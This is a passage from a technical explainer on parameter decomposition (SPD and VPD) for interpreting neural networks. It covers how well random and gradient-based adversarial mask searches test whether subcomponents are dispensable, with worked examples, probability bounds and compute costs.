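| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components had the right directions but were about 10 percent too short in the two models without an identity matrix.

A third kind of toy model has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. SPD split the first MLP matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and each used several neurons. It split the second matrix into 50 subcomponents that tend to matter together on every input, so they amount to one component of rank 50.

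Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure whether that second matrix contained 100 mechanisms or one, so its supposedly known mechanism was in doubt. APD had found 100, which they now attribute to a badly chosen k. They may well be right, but if SPD's answer is used to settle what the mechanism is, it can't also count as evidence that SPD finds the right mechanisms.

SPD gave similar results when Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three MLP blocks. It found 100 subcomponents for the 100 inputs of the two-block model and 102 for the 102 inputs of the three-block model, each spread across the blocks. These results were less clean because they depended on the random seed and because, in the two-block model, the subcomponents' effects on the neurons were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers didn't understand.

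The strength of the penalty on g also matters. In the 50-neuron model, a weak penalty left several subcomponents active for the same input. A strong penalty pushed causal importances far below 1 even for subcomponents the model needed, and the reconstruction loss rose.

These successes may not carry over to bigger models. In the five-input model, an input with one nonzero number leaves four columns dispensable. One draw in 10,000 puts all four of their sources below 0.1, so 164 million draws would include about 16,000 of these. Random sampling can cover a space this small. With 40 inputs, about 38 columns are dispensable at a time, and the chance drops to 10^-38, which is too small for such a draw to occur in any training run.

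SPD still found the right columns in the larger model. A column whose input is zero adds almost nothing at any strength, so there was probably no rare, damaging combination of ablations to find. We can't assume the same for a language model.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith took SPD from toy models towards real ones. They began with a two-layer transformer that has no MLP blocks and performs a copying task. A special token appears twice in a 64-token sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. In the known solution, the first layer marks the token that came after the special one, and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it.

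SPD recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. The second value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, needed 11. With every mask set to its minimum, m = g, the output differed from the target model's by a KL divergence of 0.0001. But the attention pattern in the first layer diverged from the original by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. This may come from positions that don't matter for the task, but it shows that two models can differ internally even when their outputs are nearly the same.

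They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They gave each decomposed matrix 768 subcomponents and trained for 20,000 steps. To discourage shortcuts, they weighted the losses that mask a random subset of layers 100 times as heavily as those that mask all layers at once or one layer at a time.

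At the end, 96 subcomponents were active on the two sentences, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99 percent reduction in size compared with the whole model. In the first MLP block, two subcomponents were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". When they removed the directions for one athlete from the original weights, the model became much less likely to name that athlete's sport, while unrelated facts remained largely intact. The edited model could still go from sport to athlete, answering "Tiger Woods" when given "The most famous athlete in golf is".

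These edits are good evidence that the three subcomponents matter, but little evidence that the rest can be removed, which is the harder claim. The evidence for that claim is the loss under random and minimum masks on two sentences. The 99 percent figure should also be read with some care. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as covering a single layer in one passage and parts of the model in another. Christensen and Smith also point out that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens.

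### What a clean result shows

Now take a finished decomposition and test it with new random masks. First, decide what counts as a failure, for instance a KL divergence above 0.1. If a fraction p of all masks fail, the chance that k independent draws miss every one of them is

(1 - p)^k

| Fraction of masks that fail | Chance that 100 draws miss them all | Chance that 1,000 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|
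| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If 1,000 draws produce no failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of masks fail. This bound comes from solving (1 - p)^1000 = 0.05, where p is the fraction of masks that fail. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of draws, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million draws without a failure.

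The number of subcomponents doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 draws give the same bound for ten subcomponents as for ten million. By comparison, testing just the pairs among 9,767 subcomponents would take about 48 million runs. The bound also requires no assumptions about how the network works.

The scope of the bound depends on how the inputs are drawn. If all 1,000 draws use the same input, the bound applies only to that input. If each draw uses a new input, the bound limits the share of failures among all pairs of inputs and masks. Even if one input in 500 failed under every possible mask, 1,000 such draws would have about a 14 percent chance of showing no failures.

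The bound also holds only for masks drawn in the same way. "Fewer than 0.3 percent of masks" means fewer than 0.3 percent of uniform random draws, and researchers who want to use an explanation don't choose their ablations uniformly at random. Training makes this worse because SPD lowers the loss on the same kind of draws. This removes failures that come up often but can't correct those that never come up, so the remaining failures tend to be ones that a random test is bad at finding.

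### The removals that random draws never reach

The natural way to use an explanation is to drop all 9,767 dispensable subcomponents, which means setting their sources to 0.

Random sampling never comes close to this. A single uniform draw has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The average of 9,767 independent draws has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 0.29 divided by the square root of 9,767, or about 0.003. Nearly every test therefore runs the dispensable subcomponents at an average strength between 0.49 and 0.51. The chance of an average of 0.4 or lower is less than 10^-84, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random numbers.

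Each draw heavily ablates about 977 subcomponents, reducing them to less than a tenth of their strength, and leaves about as many above nine tenths. The members of both groups change randomly from draw to draw, and the remaining subcomponents always have intermediate strengths.

Random sampling can miss errors when components back each other up. Suppose we extend min(1, a + b) to ten components, so that the output is 1 as long as the masks add up to at least 1, and mark all ten as dispensable. This is wrong, because removing them all drops the output to 0. Yet the sum of ten uniform draws falls below 1 with a probability of only 1 in 3,628,800 (1/10!), so a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss the error.

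A single run with every source set to 0 would reveal this error, so it makes sense to add that run to the random ones. Christensen and Smith also train on it, because its less noisy signal helps training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues use it only to check VPD, not to train it. They argue that if they trained on it, the decomposition could learn to do almost perfectly on that one setting without capturing more of the model's computation.

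Adding one special setting doesn't help with the others. Suppose a failure appears only when certain subcomponents are almost gone and certain others are almost intact, so that each source has to fall in a particular tenth of its range. The table gives the calculated odds of this happening and the time a computer running the model a million times per second would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

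| Subcomponents involved | Chance per draw | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.0003 seconds |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 8 hours |
| 20 | 10^-20 | 9.5 million years |
| 40 | 10^-40 | about 10^27 years |

The last row shows a failure that needs 20 given sources below 0.1 and 20 others above 0.9. Those 40 subcomponents are 0.4 percent of the 9,767. Random sampling is therefore good at finding failures that involve a few subcomponents or occur over a wide range of settings, but it has almost no chance of finding failures that need many subcomponents in a particular arrangement.

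Such arrangements can be simple. Suppose half of the 9,767 subcomponents each add 0.001 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.001. With random masks, these contributions mostly cancel, so the output typically moves by about 0.03. Keeping every subcomponent that adds and removing every one that subtracts moves the output by 4.9.

The average loss won't reveal rare failures either. An average of exactly zero would rule them out, because the loss is never negative and changes smoothly with the masks, so it would have to be zero everywhere. In practice the average is never zero, and Bushnaq and colleagues even advised SPD users to accept a loss as large as the interference that superposition could plausibly cause. VPD's decomposition has an average loss of 0.24 under random masks, so as many as one mask in 167 could have a loss of 40. A thousand draws would probably include one of those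 masks. But if only a fraction 10^-40 of masks had a loss of 40, they would add 4 × 10^-39 to the average, which is far too little to measure.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from toy models to language models. In decompositions trained only on random masks, including a control run for VPD, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

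## Gradient search for the most damaging ablation

Random draws almost never produce an ablation that needs dozens of subcomponents in one particular arrangement. A gradient search can often build such an arrangement step by step, because it takes little compute to work out which small changes to a mask would make the output worse. VPD uses this search both to train a decomposition and to test the result.

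The random test estimates the average reconstruction loss over all sources, while the search looks for the largest. On an input x, that is

L_adv(x) = max over all r between 0 and 1 of D( f(x | W masked with m = g + (1 - g)r), f(x | W) )

If this maximum is small, every permitted ablation leaves the output nearly unchanged, so the strict condition holds. Nobody knows how to compute the maximum for a language model, so Bushnaq and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

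### The procedure

```
run the target model on x and store its output
choose a starting value between 0 and 1 for every source r
repeat n times:
    set every mask to m = g + (1 - g) * r
    run the masked model on x
    L = distance between its output and the stored one
    compute the gradient of L with respect to every r
    r = r + step size * gradient
    replace any r below 0 with 0 and any r above 1 with 1
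set the masks once more, run the model and report L
```

The gradient lists, for each source, the rate at which the loss would rise if that source increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the model, regardless of the list's length. "Projected" refers to the clipping in the second-to-last line, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. "Descent" comes from the method's more common use, minimising a function, but here the steps go in the direction that increases the loss.

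The search can change nothing except the sources. The input, the weights and the causal importances all stay fixed, and a source affects the loss only through its mask:

rate of change of L with r = (1 - g) × rate of change of L with m

For a component with g = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the search never ablates it. The search therefore can't do damage by deleting components that are necessary under the explanation. It can ablate the remainders along with the dispensable subcomponents.

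### Two steps by hand

Let a model have four components, K, A, B and C, with masks k, a, b and c, and let its output be

5k + a - b - c

The intact model outputs 4. Suppose the predictor gives K a causal importance of 1 and the other three a causal importance of 0. Then k stays at 1, and a, b and c equal their sources. If the loss is the squared error, it is e^2, where e = 1 + a - b - c. The gradient is 2e for A and -2e for each of B and C.

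The search starts at a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and c = 0.6, with a step size of 0.5. At the start e is 0.2, so the gradient is 0.4 for A and -0.4 for the other two sources, and each source moves by 0.2. This raises e to 0.8, so each source moves by 0.8 on the next step.

| | a | b | c | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| After the first step | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.64 |
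| Second step, before clipping | 1.5 | -0.3 | -0.4 | | |
| Second step, after clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In two steps the search has found the worst permitted ablation, which keeps A and removes B and C. The simpler tests would have found something, but less. Removing any one of the three, or all of them together, changes the output by 1 and gives a loss of 1. (Removing K would give a loss of 25, but nobody claimed that the model could do without K.)

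The result depends on the starting point. From a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the output is 3.7, which is too low instead of too high. This reverses the uphill direction, so the search lowers a and raises b and c until the output is 3 and the loss is 1. It stops there because every source is at a limit of its range and the gradient points beyond it. This is a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but not the highest overall. One in six uniformly random starting points leads there, and the rest lead to the true maximum.

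If all three sources start at 1, the masked model is identical to the target model. The loss is then at its lowest possible value and the gradient is zero, so the sources never change. The search has to start somewhere else, for instance at random values.

### Training against the search

During VPD's training, the search changes the sources to raise the loss that the subcomponents and the predictor are trained to lower.

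In the example, the search ends with sources of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Raising the causal importance of B or C slightly then raises that component's mask by the same amount and brings the output closer to 4, so gradient descent raises the causal importance of both. Training can instead change the components themselves, for instance by moving the cancelling parts of A and B into one component so that no mask can separate them. Goodfire therefore describes the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the predictor's selection.

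A full search at every training step would be slow, so VPD keeps one set of sources for the whole training run. It updates them three times per training step using Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient. The first two updates change only the sources. The third uses the same forward and backward pass that trains the decomposition. The learning rate is 0.01, after a warm-up over the first 2.5 percent of training. As in the random loss, each run of the model masks only a random subset of the 24 matrices.

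Each subcomponent and remainder has a separate source at each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch, for a total of about 1.3 billion sources. Each source is tied to a place in the batch rather than to a particular text, so the search continues from the sources' current values when the next 64 texts arrive.

With Adam, a source typically moves by no more than about 0.01 per update. Crossing the range from 0 to 1 therefore takes roughly 100 updates, or 33 training steps, during which the same position in the batch holds 33 different texts. The source can adapt only a little to any one text, so it tends to drift towards values that do damage on many texts, which is mostly desirable.

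### Fresh sources for evaluation

Persistence saves time, but Bushnaq and colleagues call it unprincipled. They worry that the sources could get stuck in a local extremum during training, and that the adversarial loss would then no longer expose damaging ablations.

The four-component model shows how this could happen. Suppose training has raised the causal importances of B and C to 1. Both masks are now fixed, and the output is 3 + a. The explanation is still wrong, because removing A lowers the output from 4 to 3. But the earlier search left A's source at 1, where the output is exactly right and the gradient is zero, so the source does not move. If the penalty on g holds B and C slightly below 1, the output is slightly above 4 and the search pushes A's source upwards, but it is already at its maximum. In both cases the adversarial loss stays close to zero, while a new search from a = 0.5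 would find the error in one step.

In a language model, changes in the texts and subsets of matrices would probably get many such sources unstuck. Still, a low loss under persistent sources could mean either that the decomposition is good or that the search is stuck.

To evaluate a decomposition, VPD therefore starts a new search on every batch and takes more steps. It also uses the same sources for every text in the batch, so that the sources can't be tailored to a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss from this search their most important measure of a decomposition. Their rule of thumb is to keep the number of steps times the learning rate near 2, so the learning rate is about 0.1 for 20 steps and 0.01 for 200. If each update moves a source by about the learning rate, the source can then cross its whole range and come back. They advise more steps for deeper models.

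The learning rate has to fall as the number of steps rises because large steps can jump over a maximum. The earlier output ReLU(2m - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2m) is 1 at both ends of the range and 0 in the middle, so the squared error peaks at 1 when m = 0.5. Starting from m = 0.8, plain gradient steps of size 1 overshoot the middle and land on m = 0, where the loss and the gradient are both zero. With a step size of 0.1, the search keeps jumping around between 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss at the last step can be anything from 0.04 to 1. With a step size of 0.01, the search takes 12 steps to reach the middle but then stays within 0.04 of it, where the loss is at least 0.84.

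At the last training step, the loss was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the persistent sources. Fresh sources gave a loss of 0.93 on the evaluation data. The 0.57 and 0.93 aren't strictly comparable because they come from different texts, but the fresh search produced a higher loss even though it was restricted to sharing sources across a batch. A much longer search reached a loss of 40, so 0.93 isn't the worst case.

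### How VPD weights its losses

VPD's training loss is a weighted sum. The last column below multiplies each weight by the value at the end of training.

| Loss | Weight | Value at the end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, adversarial masks | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Reconstruction, random masks | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Penalties on causal importance and its frequency | 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 1,102 (combined) | 0.22 |
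| Size of the remainders | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24 |

The frequency penalty is new in VPD. It is larger for one subcomponent that matters half of the time than for two that each matter a quarter of the time, which discourages subcomponents that serve two unrelated functions. In both penalties on g, the exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalties therefore favour spreading importance over subcomponents that can substitute for each other early in training, and concentrating it on a few later.

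The remainders make up 97 percent of the total, but this share is a poor guide to their influence on training, which depends on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this weight can be set far too high without much harm. The weight on causal importance, by contrast, is one of the most sensitive settings.

They give the random and adversarial reconstruction losses equal weight and tune the other losses around them. The random loss, they write, is there mainly to prevent training from stalling early on. Training would probably stall without it because an untrained decomposition does so badly under the worst masks that small improvements make no visible difference, whereas random masks are mild enough for training to make progress. The random loss also stops training from concentrating on the worst case at the expense of ordinary masks.

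The random loss can also help if the search gets stuck. In the example with A's source stuck at 1, random masks give an average loss of 1/3, which is large enough to reveal during training that the model needs A.

Evidence from outside the group is mixed on whether these losses help. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's components scored 37 percent in GPT-2 small, but only 20 percent in Gemma-2-2B, which is the score expected from guessing, and 22 percent in Qwen-3-8B. Their own method scored between 57 and 68 percent. When they tested VPD's ablation and weight losses separately, the losses had mixed effects on VPD and generally made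 one of their own methods worse.

They measured how easy components are to interpret and how precisely one can edit the model with them, but not whether components are dispensable, which is what the ablation losses are meant to test. They also decomposed only one matrix per model, so failures that involve several matrices could not occur. But they make a plausible point about depth: VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers. The gradients that steer the adversarial search pass back through the same layers.

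### Where the method comes from

PGD is an old method for optimisation within limits, and machine learning researchers know it best from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person hardly notices but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. PGD finds such changes by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels and clipping each pixel to a narrow band around its original value after every step. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on images altered in this way. VPD uses the same procedure, but it optimises sources instead of pixel changes and measures error against the target model's output instead of the correct label.

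Bushnaq and colleagues note that two other ideas in VPD have precedents in the same field. The first is sharing sources across a batch. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) did the equivalent for images when they looked for "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different images. The second is VPD's use of persistent sources. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) and *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) similarly reused perturbations from one training step to the next, because a new search for every batch makes training slow.

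Gradient search can be less reliable for masks than for image attacks. An image attack stays close to the original image, so the gradient at the start is a fair guide to the whole permitted region. A mask can go all the way from 1 to 0, and the gradient can be badly misleading over that distance because it describes only the area near the starting point.

### Why a failed search proves little

Researchers working on image classifiers have published many defences that withstood the attacks in their own papers but then failed against stronger or better adapted ones. These failures show that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If a search for the most damaging ablation ends with a loss of 0.9, the maximum is at least 0.9 but could be 40.

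The gradient may be zero even when a damaging ablation exists. In the backup example min(1, a + b), suppose a search starts at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6. The output is 1, and small changes to either mask leave it at 1, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves.

| Output | Largest possible loss (squared error) | Random starts that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + a - b - c | 4 | 5 in 6 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 in 2 |
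| min(1, sum of ten masks) | 1 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

In the last two rows, the gradient search detects the failure no better than random sampling, because the search can only start climbing from a mask that already changes the output.

Transformers also have flat regions, because attention heads turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which becomes nearly flat when one score is far above the rest. If a head scores two positions and the first leads by 10 points, the first receives 99.995 percent of the attention, and lowering its score by a tenth of a point makes almost no difference. But if one component adds 20 points to the first position's score, removing that component puts the second position 10 points ahead, and it receives nearly all the attention. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that, in their circuit analysis, gradients through such a head underestimate the effect of an ablation.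 A search that follows gradients is open to the same error.

A very small gradient can be almost as bad as none. In the earlier example of 9,767 subcomponents that each add or subtract 0.001, the gradient of the squared error at a random start is typically about 0.00006 per source. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent would move each source by only about 0.000006. Adam and similar methods rescale the gradient, so each source moves by about 0.1 per step and the search reaches the maximum change of 4.9 within about ten steps.

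The search can also stop too early or start in the wrong place. In the first row of the table, one random start misses the maximum one time in six, two independent starts miss it one time in 36, and five miss it about one time in 7,800. Restarts are therefore an easy way to strengthen a search, if one keeps the worst mask from all of them instead of the average. They help much less in the last row, where even a thousand starts would almost certainly miss the maximum.

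Bushnaq and colleagues call their search "relatively primitive" and expect better ones to be possible. They suggest, among other things, concentrating the search on promising directions, such as restoring the subcomponents that matter on other texts in the same batch. Restoring those combinations must be harmless if one wants to merge explanations of different inputs.

A search can therefore refute the claim that the components are dispensable in every combination, but failed searches can't prove it, however many are run. One damaging mask is enough to refute the claim, even if the search was crude or missed the worst mask, and anyone can confirm the damage by running the model once with that mask.

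A gradient search that finds no failure is in one respect weaker evidence than a random test that finds none. A thousand random masks without a failure put an upper bound on the share of masks that fail, but a thousand unsuccessful searches from random starting points bound only the share of starting points from which this particular search finds a failure. The searches don't establish how many damaging masks exist or how bad they are.

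### What the search costs

Testing a random mask takes one forward pass (one run of the model). Each step of the gradient search takes a forward pass to measure the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

| Procedure | Forward passes of the masked model | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test with k random masks | k | 0 |
| Search with n steps | n + 1 | n |
| VPD training step, random loss | 1 | 1 |
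| VPD training step, adversarial loss | 3 | 3 |

A backward pass takes between one and two times as much compute as a forward pass, depending on whether it computes gradients only for the sources or also for the weights. A 20-step search therefore takes about as much compute as 41 to 61 random masks, and a 320-step search as much as 641 to 961. The compute for 1,000 random masks would be enough for 16 to 24 searches of 20 steps each.

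Whether random masks or gradient searches make better use of that budget depends on the failure. When many small contributions cancel, as with the 9,767 subcomponents above, a search finds in ten steps a failure that random masks have essentially no chance of finding. If a failure affects 1 percent of masks and the gradient is flat everywhere else, 1,000 random masks will almost certainly hit it, while two dozen searches probably won't.

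Adding the adversarial loss during training raises the number of forward and backward passes through the masked model from one each to four each. By a rough count of multiplications, this increases the compute per training step by only about 60 percent. The predictor, which is much larger than the target model, uses the most compute, and it runs only once per step with or without the search. A fresh 20-step search at every training step would avoid the trapped sources, but the search alone would need 20 forward and backward passes, compared with three for VPD's persistent sources.

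## How far the search should be restricted

A gradient search is good at finding masks that make thousands of tiny contributions add up, none of which would matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think an unlimited search is too strict a test. It would reject some decompositions that most researchers would call correct, because networks in superposition constantly produce small errors.

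### Noise from idle circuits

Suppose a network has one circuit that looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another that does arithmetic with months. If the network has more circuits than neurons, circuits have to share neurons, and each leaks a little into the others. The vectors in VPD's target model have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by 1/√768, or about 0.036. If the Eiffel Tower circuit writes along one such direction and the month circuit reads along the other, the month circuit picks up about 3.6 percent of what the Eiffel Tower circuit writes, with a positive or negative sign.

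On a question about Paris, the month circuit and many others are idle but still pass on a bit of leaked signal. The signs of these signals are unrelated, so most of the noise cancels and the answer doesn't change. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to call these circuits dispensable, since the model in some sense isn't using them.

That isn't possible with a worst-case search. In a hypothetical network, 10,000 idle parts each add either 0.01 or -0.01 to an output, independently and with equal probability. With every part intact, the noise typically adds up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the network works despite it.

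A random mask m reduces one part's contribution by 0.01 × (1 - m). For a uniform draw, the mean square of 1 - m is 1/3. Because the signs are independent, the mean squares add up, and the root mean square of the total shift is

0.01 × √(10,000 × 1/3) = 0.58

The worst mask removes every part with a negative sign and keeps the rest. About 5,000 parts are negative, so the output moves by

0.01 × 5,000 = 50

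That is 87 times the typical shift under random masks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a random mask produces a shift even a tenth as large is below 10^-17, assuming the intact noise has its typical size of 1.

Training the predictor against this search would ruin the explanation. Suppose a shift of more than 1 counts as a failure. If n parts are marked dispensable, the search can move the output by about 0.01 × n/2, so n can't exceed 200. The predictor would have to mark the other 9,800 parts as important, although none of them does anything useful on this input.

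### One set of sources for many inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to penalise systematic defects, where one choice of ablations changes the output on many inputs it shouldn't affect. They don't want it to exploit noise by tuning the ablations to a single input.

In their example, an editor tries to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by ablating subcomponents that matter only in biology contexts. The edited model should behave as before on other texts. Because the editor chose the mask to target biology, it is very unlikely to match the noise on, say, a recipe. If 300 of the 10,000 parts above were biology parts, removing them would typically shift the output on the recipe by 0.01 × √300, or about 0.17. If the mask did happen to match the noise on one recipe, the edit would go wrong on that recipe but not on the next. If the decomposition were systematically defective,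 however, the editor might well pick a mask that damages the model's output on many unrelated texts.

The remedy is to make the search use one set of sources for a batch of texts. The masks can still differ between texts because the causal importances differ, but the search can no longer remove a subcomponent on one text and restore it on another just because the noise has changed sign.

To see how much this helps, suppose one mask has to serve 128 inputs, and every part has an independent random sign on each of them. For one part, the average of the 128 signs is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or 0.088. To push the average output upwards, the search removes the parts whose average sign is negative. Keeping only the useful half of a bell curve yields about 0.4 standard deviations per part, which is 0.035 here. The average shift is then

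10,000 × 0.01 × 0.035 = 3.5

| Choice of mask | Shift in the output | Parts that can count as dispensable if the shift must stay within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | all 10,000 |
| Worst for a single input | 50 | 200 |
| Worst for 128 inputs together | 3.5 | about 2,800 |
| Worst for 10,000 inputs together | 0.4 | all 10,000 |

The two rows for shared masks assume that the search pushes every output in the same direction. KL divergence rises whichever way the output moves, so a real search could push some outputs up and others down, but this helps only a little. The root mean square shift for 128 inputs is at most about 5.4, according to a standard estimate for random matrices.

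Sharing doesn't weaken the search for systematic defects. If 1,000 parts have the same sign on every input, removing them moves every output by 10, however many texts are in the batch. Smaller defects are harder to recognise. Removing 100 such parts would move every output by 1, but the search can force an average shift of 3.5 across 128 inputs by exploiting noise alone, so a loss of that size could come from a defect or from noise.

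One could tell the two apart by applying the finished mask to new texts. In the example, a mask tuned to the noise of 128 inputs would typically shift a new input by only about 0.7, in a random direction, while a systematic defect would do as much damage on new texts as on old ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use the same sources for the whole data set, which would have a similar effect, but that this would take too much computation during training.

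Sharing also hides some real failures. Suppose the output is 1 + ReLU(a - b) on one text and 1 + ReLU(b - a) on another. Removing B alone changes only the first output, and removing A alone changes only the second. Separate sources can make both texts fail, but shared sources can make only one fail, which halves the average loss. If each of 128 texts failed under its own arrangement and no two arrangements were compatible, the average would drop to 1/128 of its value with separate sources. The strict condition counts all of these as failures, and they might matter to someone who wants to explain a single text.

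### Looser rules during training

VPD applies this restriction only when it evaluates a decomposition. In training, every text in the batch and every token position has its own source, which seems to be the arrangement that lets a search exploit noise.

However, the persistent sources move too slowly to adapt much to any one text. With the 10,000 noisy parts, the two updates before the training loss can move each source by about 0.02 in the damaging direction. That shifts the output by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, compared with 50 for a search that runs to the end. The positions the sources reached on earlier texts are no better than random for the new text's noise.

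How much this slowness helps depends on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same two updates could shift the output by 20. Strengthening the training search with larger steps might therefore teach the predictor to mark noise as important, and longer explanations might be the only sign.

### When there is only one prompt

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and optimise a new set of causal importances for one prompt, with a reconstruction loss that covers only the prediction of interest. With only one prompt, they cannot share sources across inputs, so they need another way to keep the search away from the noise.

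The original predictor first runs on the prompt, and the adversarial search can then choose masks only for the subcomponents to which the predictor gives an importance above 0. These are also called "alive", which here means alive at this token position in this prompt, not alive at all after training. All other subcomponents get random masks. At an average position, the search controls 205 subcomponents. If each contributed noise of 0.01, the worst mask could shift the output by only about 1, and random masks on the remaining thousands would typically add less than 0.6.

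This is a sensible filter, but it relies on the predictor that the search is supposed to check. If the predictor wrongly gives a subcomponent an importance of 0 on the prompt, the new optimisation can't add it back, because its importance stays fixed at 0. The search can't expose the mistake either. Random masks still might, unless the failure appears only with one particular arrangement of many subcomponents.

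A low adversarial loss on a single prompt therefore supports a narrower claim than a low loss on a batch. It means that the search found no harmful way to ablate the subcomponents that the new explanation dropped from the predictor's original selection. The thousands of subcomponents that the predictor had already left out are tested only by random ablation.

### How much robustness is enough

If a decomposition withstands too few different ablations, its explanations of single inputs may not combine into an account of the whole model. But a test that is too strict rules out short explanations because of noise. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be.

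One proposal is to restrict the search to ablations that people might realistically perform when they use a decomposition to understand or edit a model, and to inputs where they would care about the result. If people are unlikely to perform a damaging ablation, failures under other ablations may not matter. Even a damaging ablation may be tolerable if it spoils the model's output on only a few inputs.

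They also weaken their own objection by conceding that the idle circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, although this matters only when someone ablates a very particular set of components on a very particular input. An explanation that omits these circuits is mostly rather than completely faithful, but they usually consider the shorter description worth the loss. The 10,000 parts are therefore not dispensable under the strict definition, and the search result that moves the output by 50 is correct. One can still dispute whether the strict definition is the right one to use.

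Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to avoid a sharp line between important and unimportant subcomponents. They would train a predictor to give each one a cut-off on a scale from short, rough explanations to long, accurate ones. A reader could then drop the idle circuits for a quick overview and restore them for a closer look. This would make the choice visible, but someone would still have to decide how much accuracy a given use requires.

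In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss the same noise from outside the parameter decomposition project. They study small networks that represent many features in fewer dimensions, which creates unwanted connections between features. They trained two networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. This supports treating the unwanted connections as noise, since a mechanism that the task required would probably appear in both networks.

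But one can't simply discard the small connections. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found useful and unwanted connections of similar sizes. To tell the two apart, they removed one connection at a time and counted it as real if the network's loss on its task rose by more than 0.0001. VPD instead measures the distance from the target model's output, so its loss goes up even if removing some noise makes the network better at its task.

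Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore this noise, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. Their note is informal, and they have low confidence in all of it. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. If that is right, an attacker could make the noise matter by finding inputs that line it up, without choosing a mask.

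### Who decides what is realistic?

Which ablations are realistic depends on how the decomposition will be used. Merging explanations restores sets of subcomponents that matter on other inputs, while editing a model removes the subcomponents for one topic. Defending a model against attack requires preparing for any ablation an attacker might find useful. A decomposition can therefore be robust enough for editing but not for merging explanations or defending against attack.

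Even the needs of someone editing the model are hard to predict. The Goodfire post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a later experiment on the same 67-million-parameter model, in which rescaling one subcomponent in the last layer destroyed the model's ability to predict German. The edit raised the loss on German to about 10.8, the level of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, and could do so while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. It barely affected French and Spanish, although the training objective had protected only English.

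This is encouraging for the practical view, because a useful edit had few side effects even though the decomposition fails badly under a long adversarial search. However, the edit involved only one subcomponent, and merging explanations can involve hundreds.

It also used multipliers that neither test covers. The most effective version of the edit gave the subcomponent a negative multiplier, which reversed the sign of its contribution, and another version amplified it far beyond its normal strength. Random sampling and adversarial search both keep every mask between 0 and 1, so even a perfect result on both would have guaranteed nothing about either version. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues make the model complete emoticons with an "o" by replacing a subcomponent's U vector, which no mask can do.

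The German edit also damaged Italian. The subcomponent turned out not to be purely German, contrary to its automatically generated label. This is probably not a failure of robustness, because the condition rules out changes only on inputs where the subcomponent has an importance of 0, and the predictor may well have marked it as important on Italian text. No search over masks would have corrected the label, so an editor who relies on labels can do unexpected damage even with a perfectly robust decomposition.

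### Search steps as a measure

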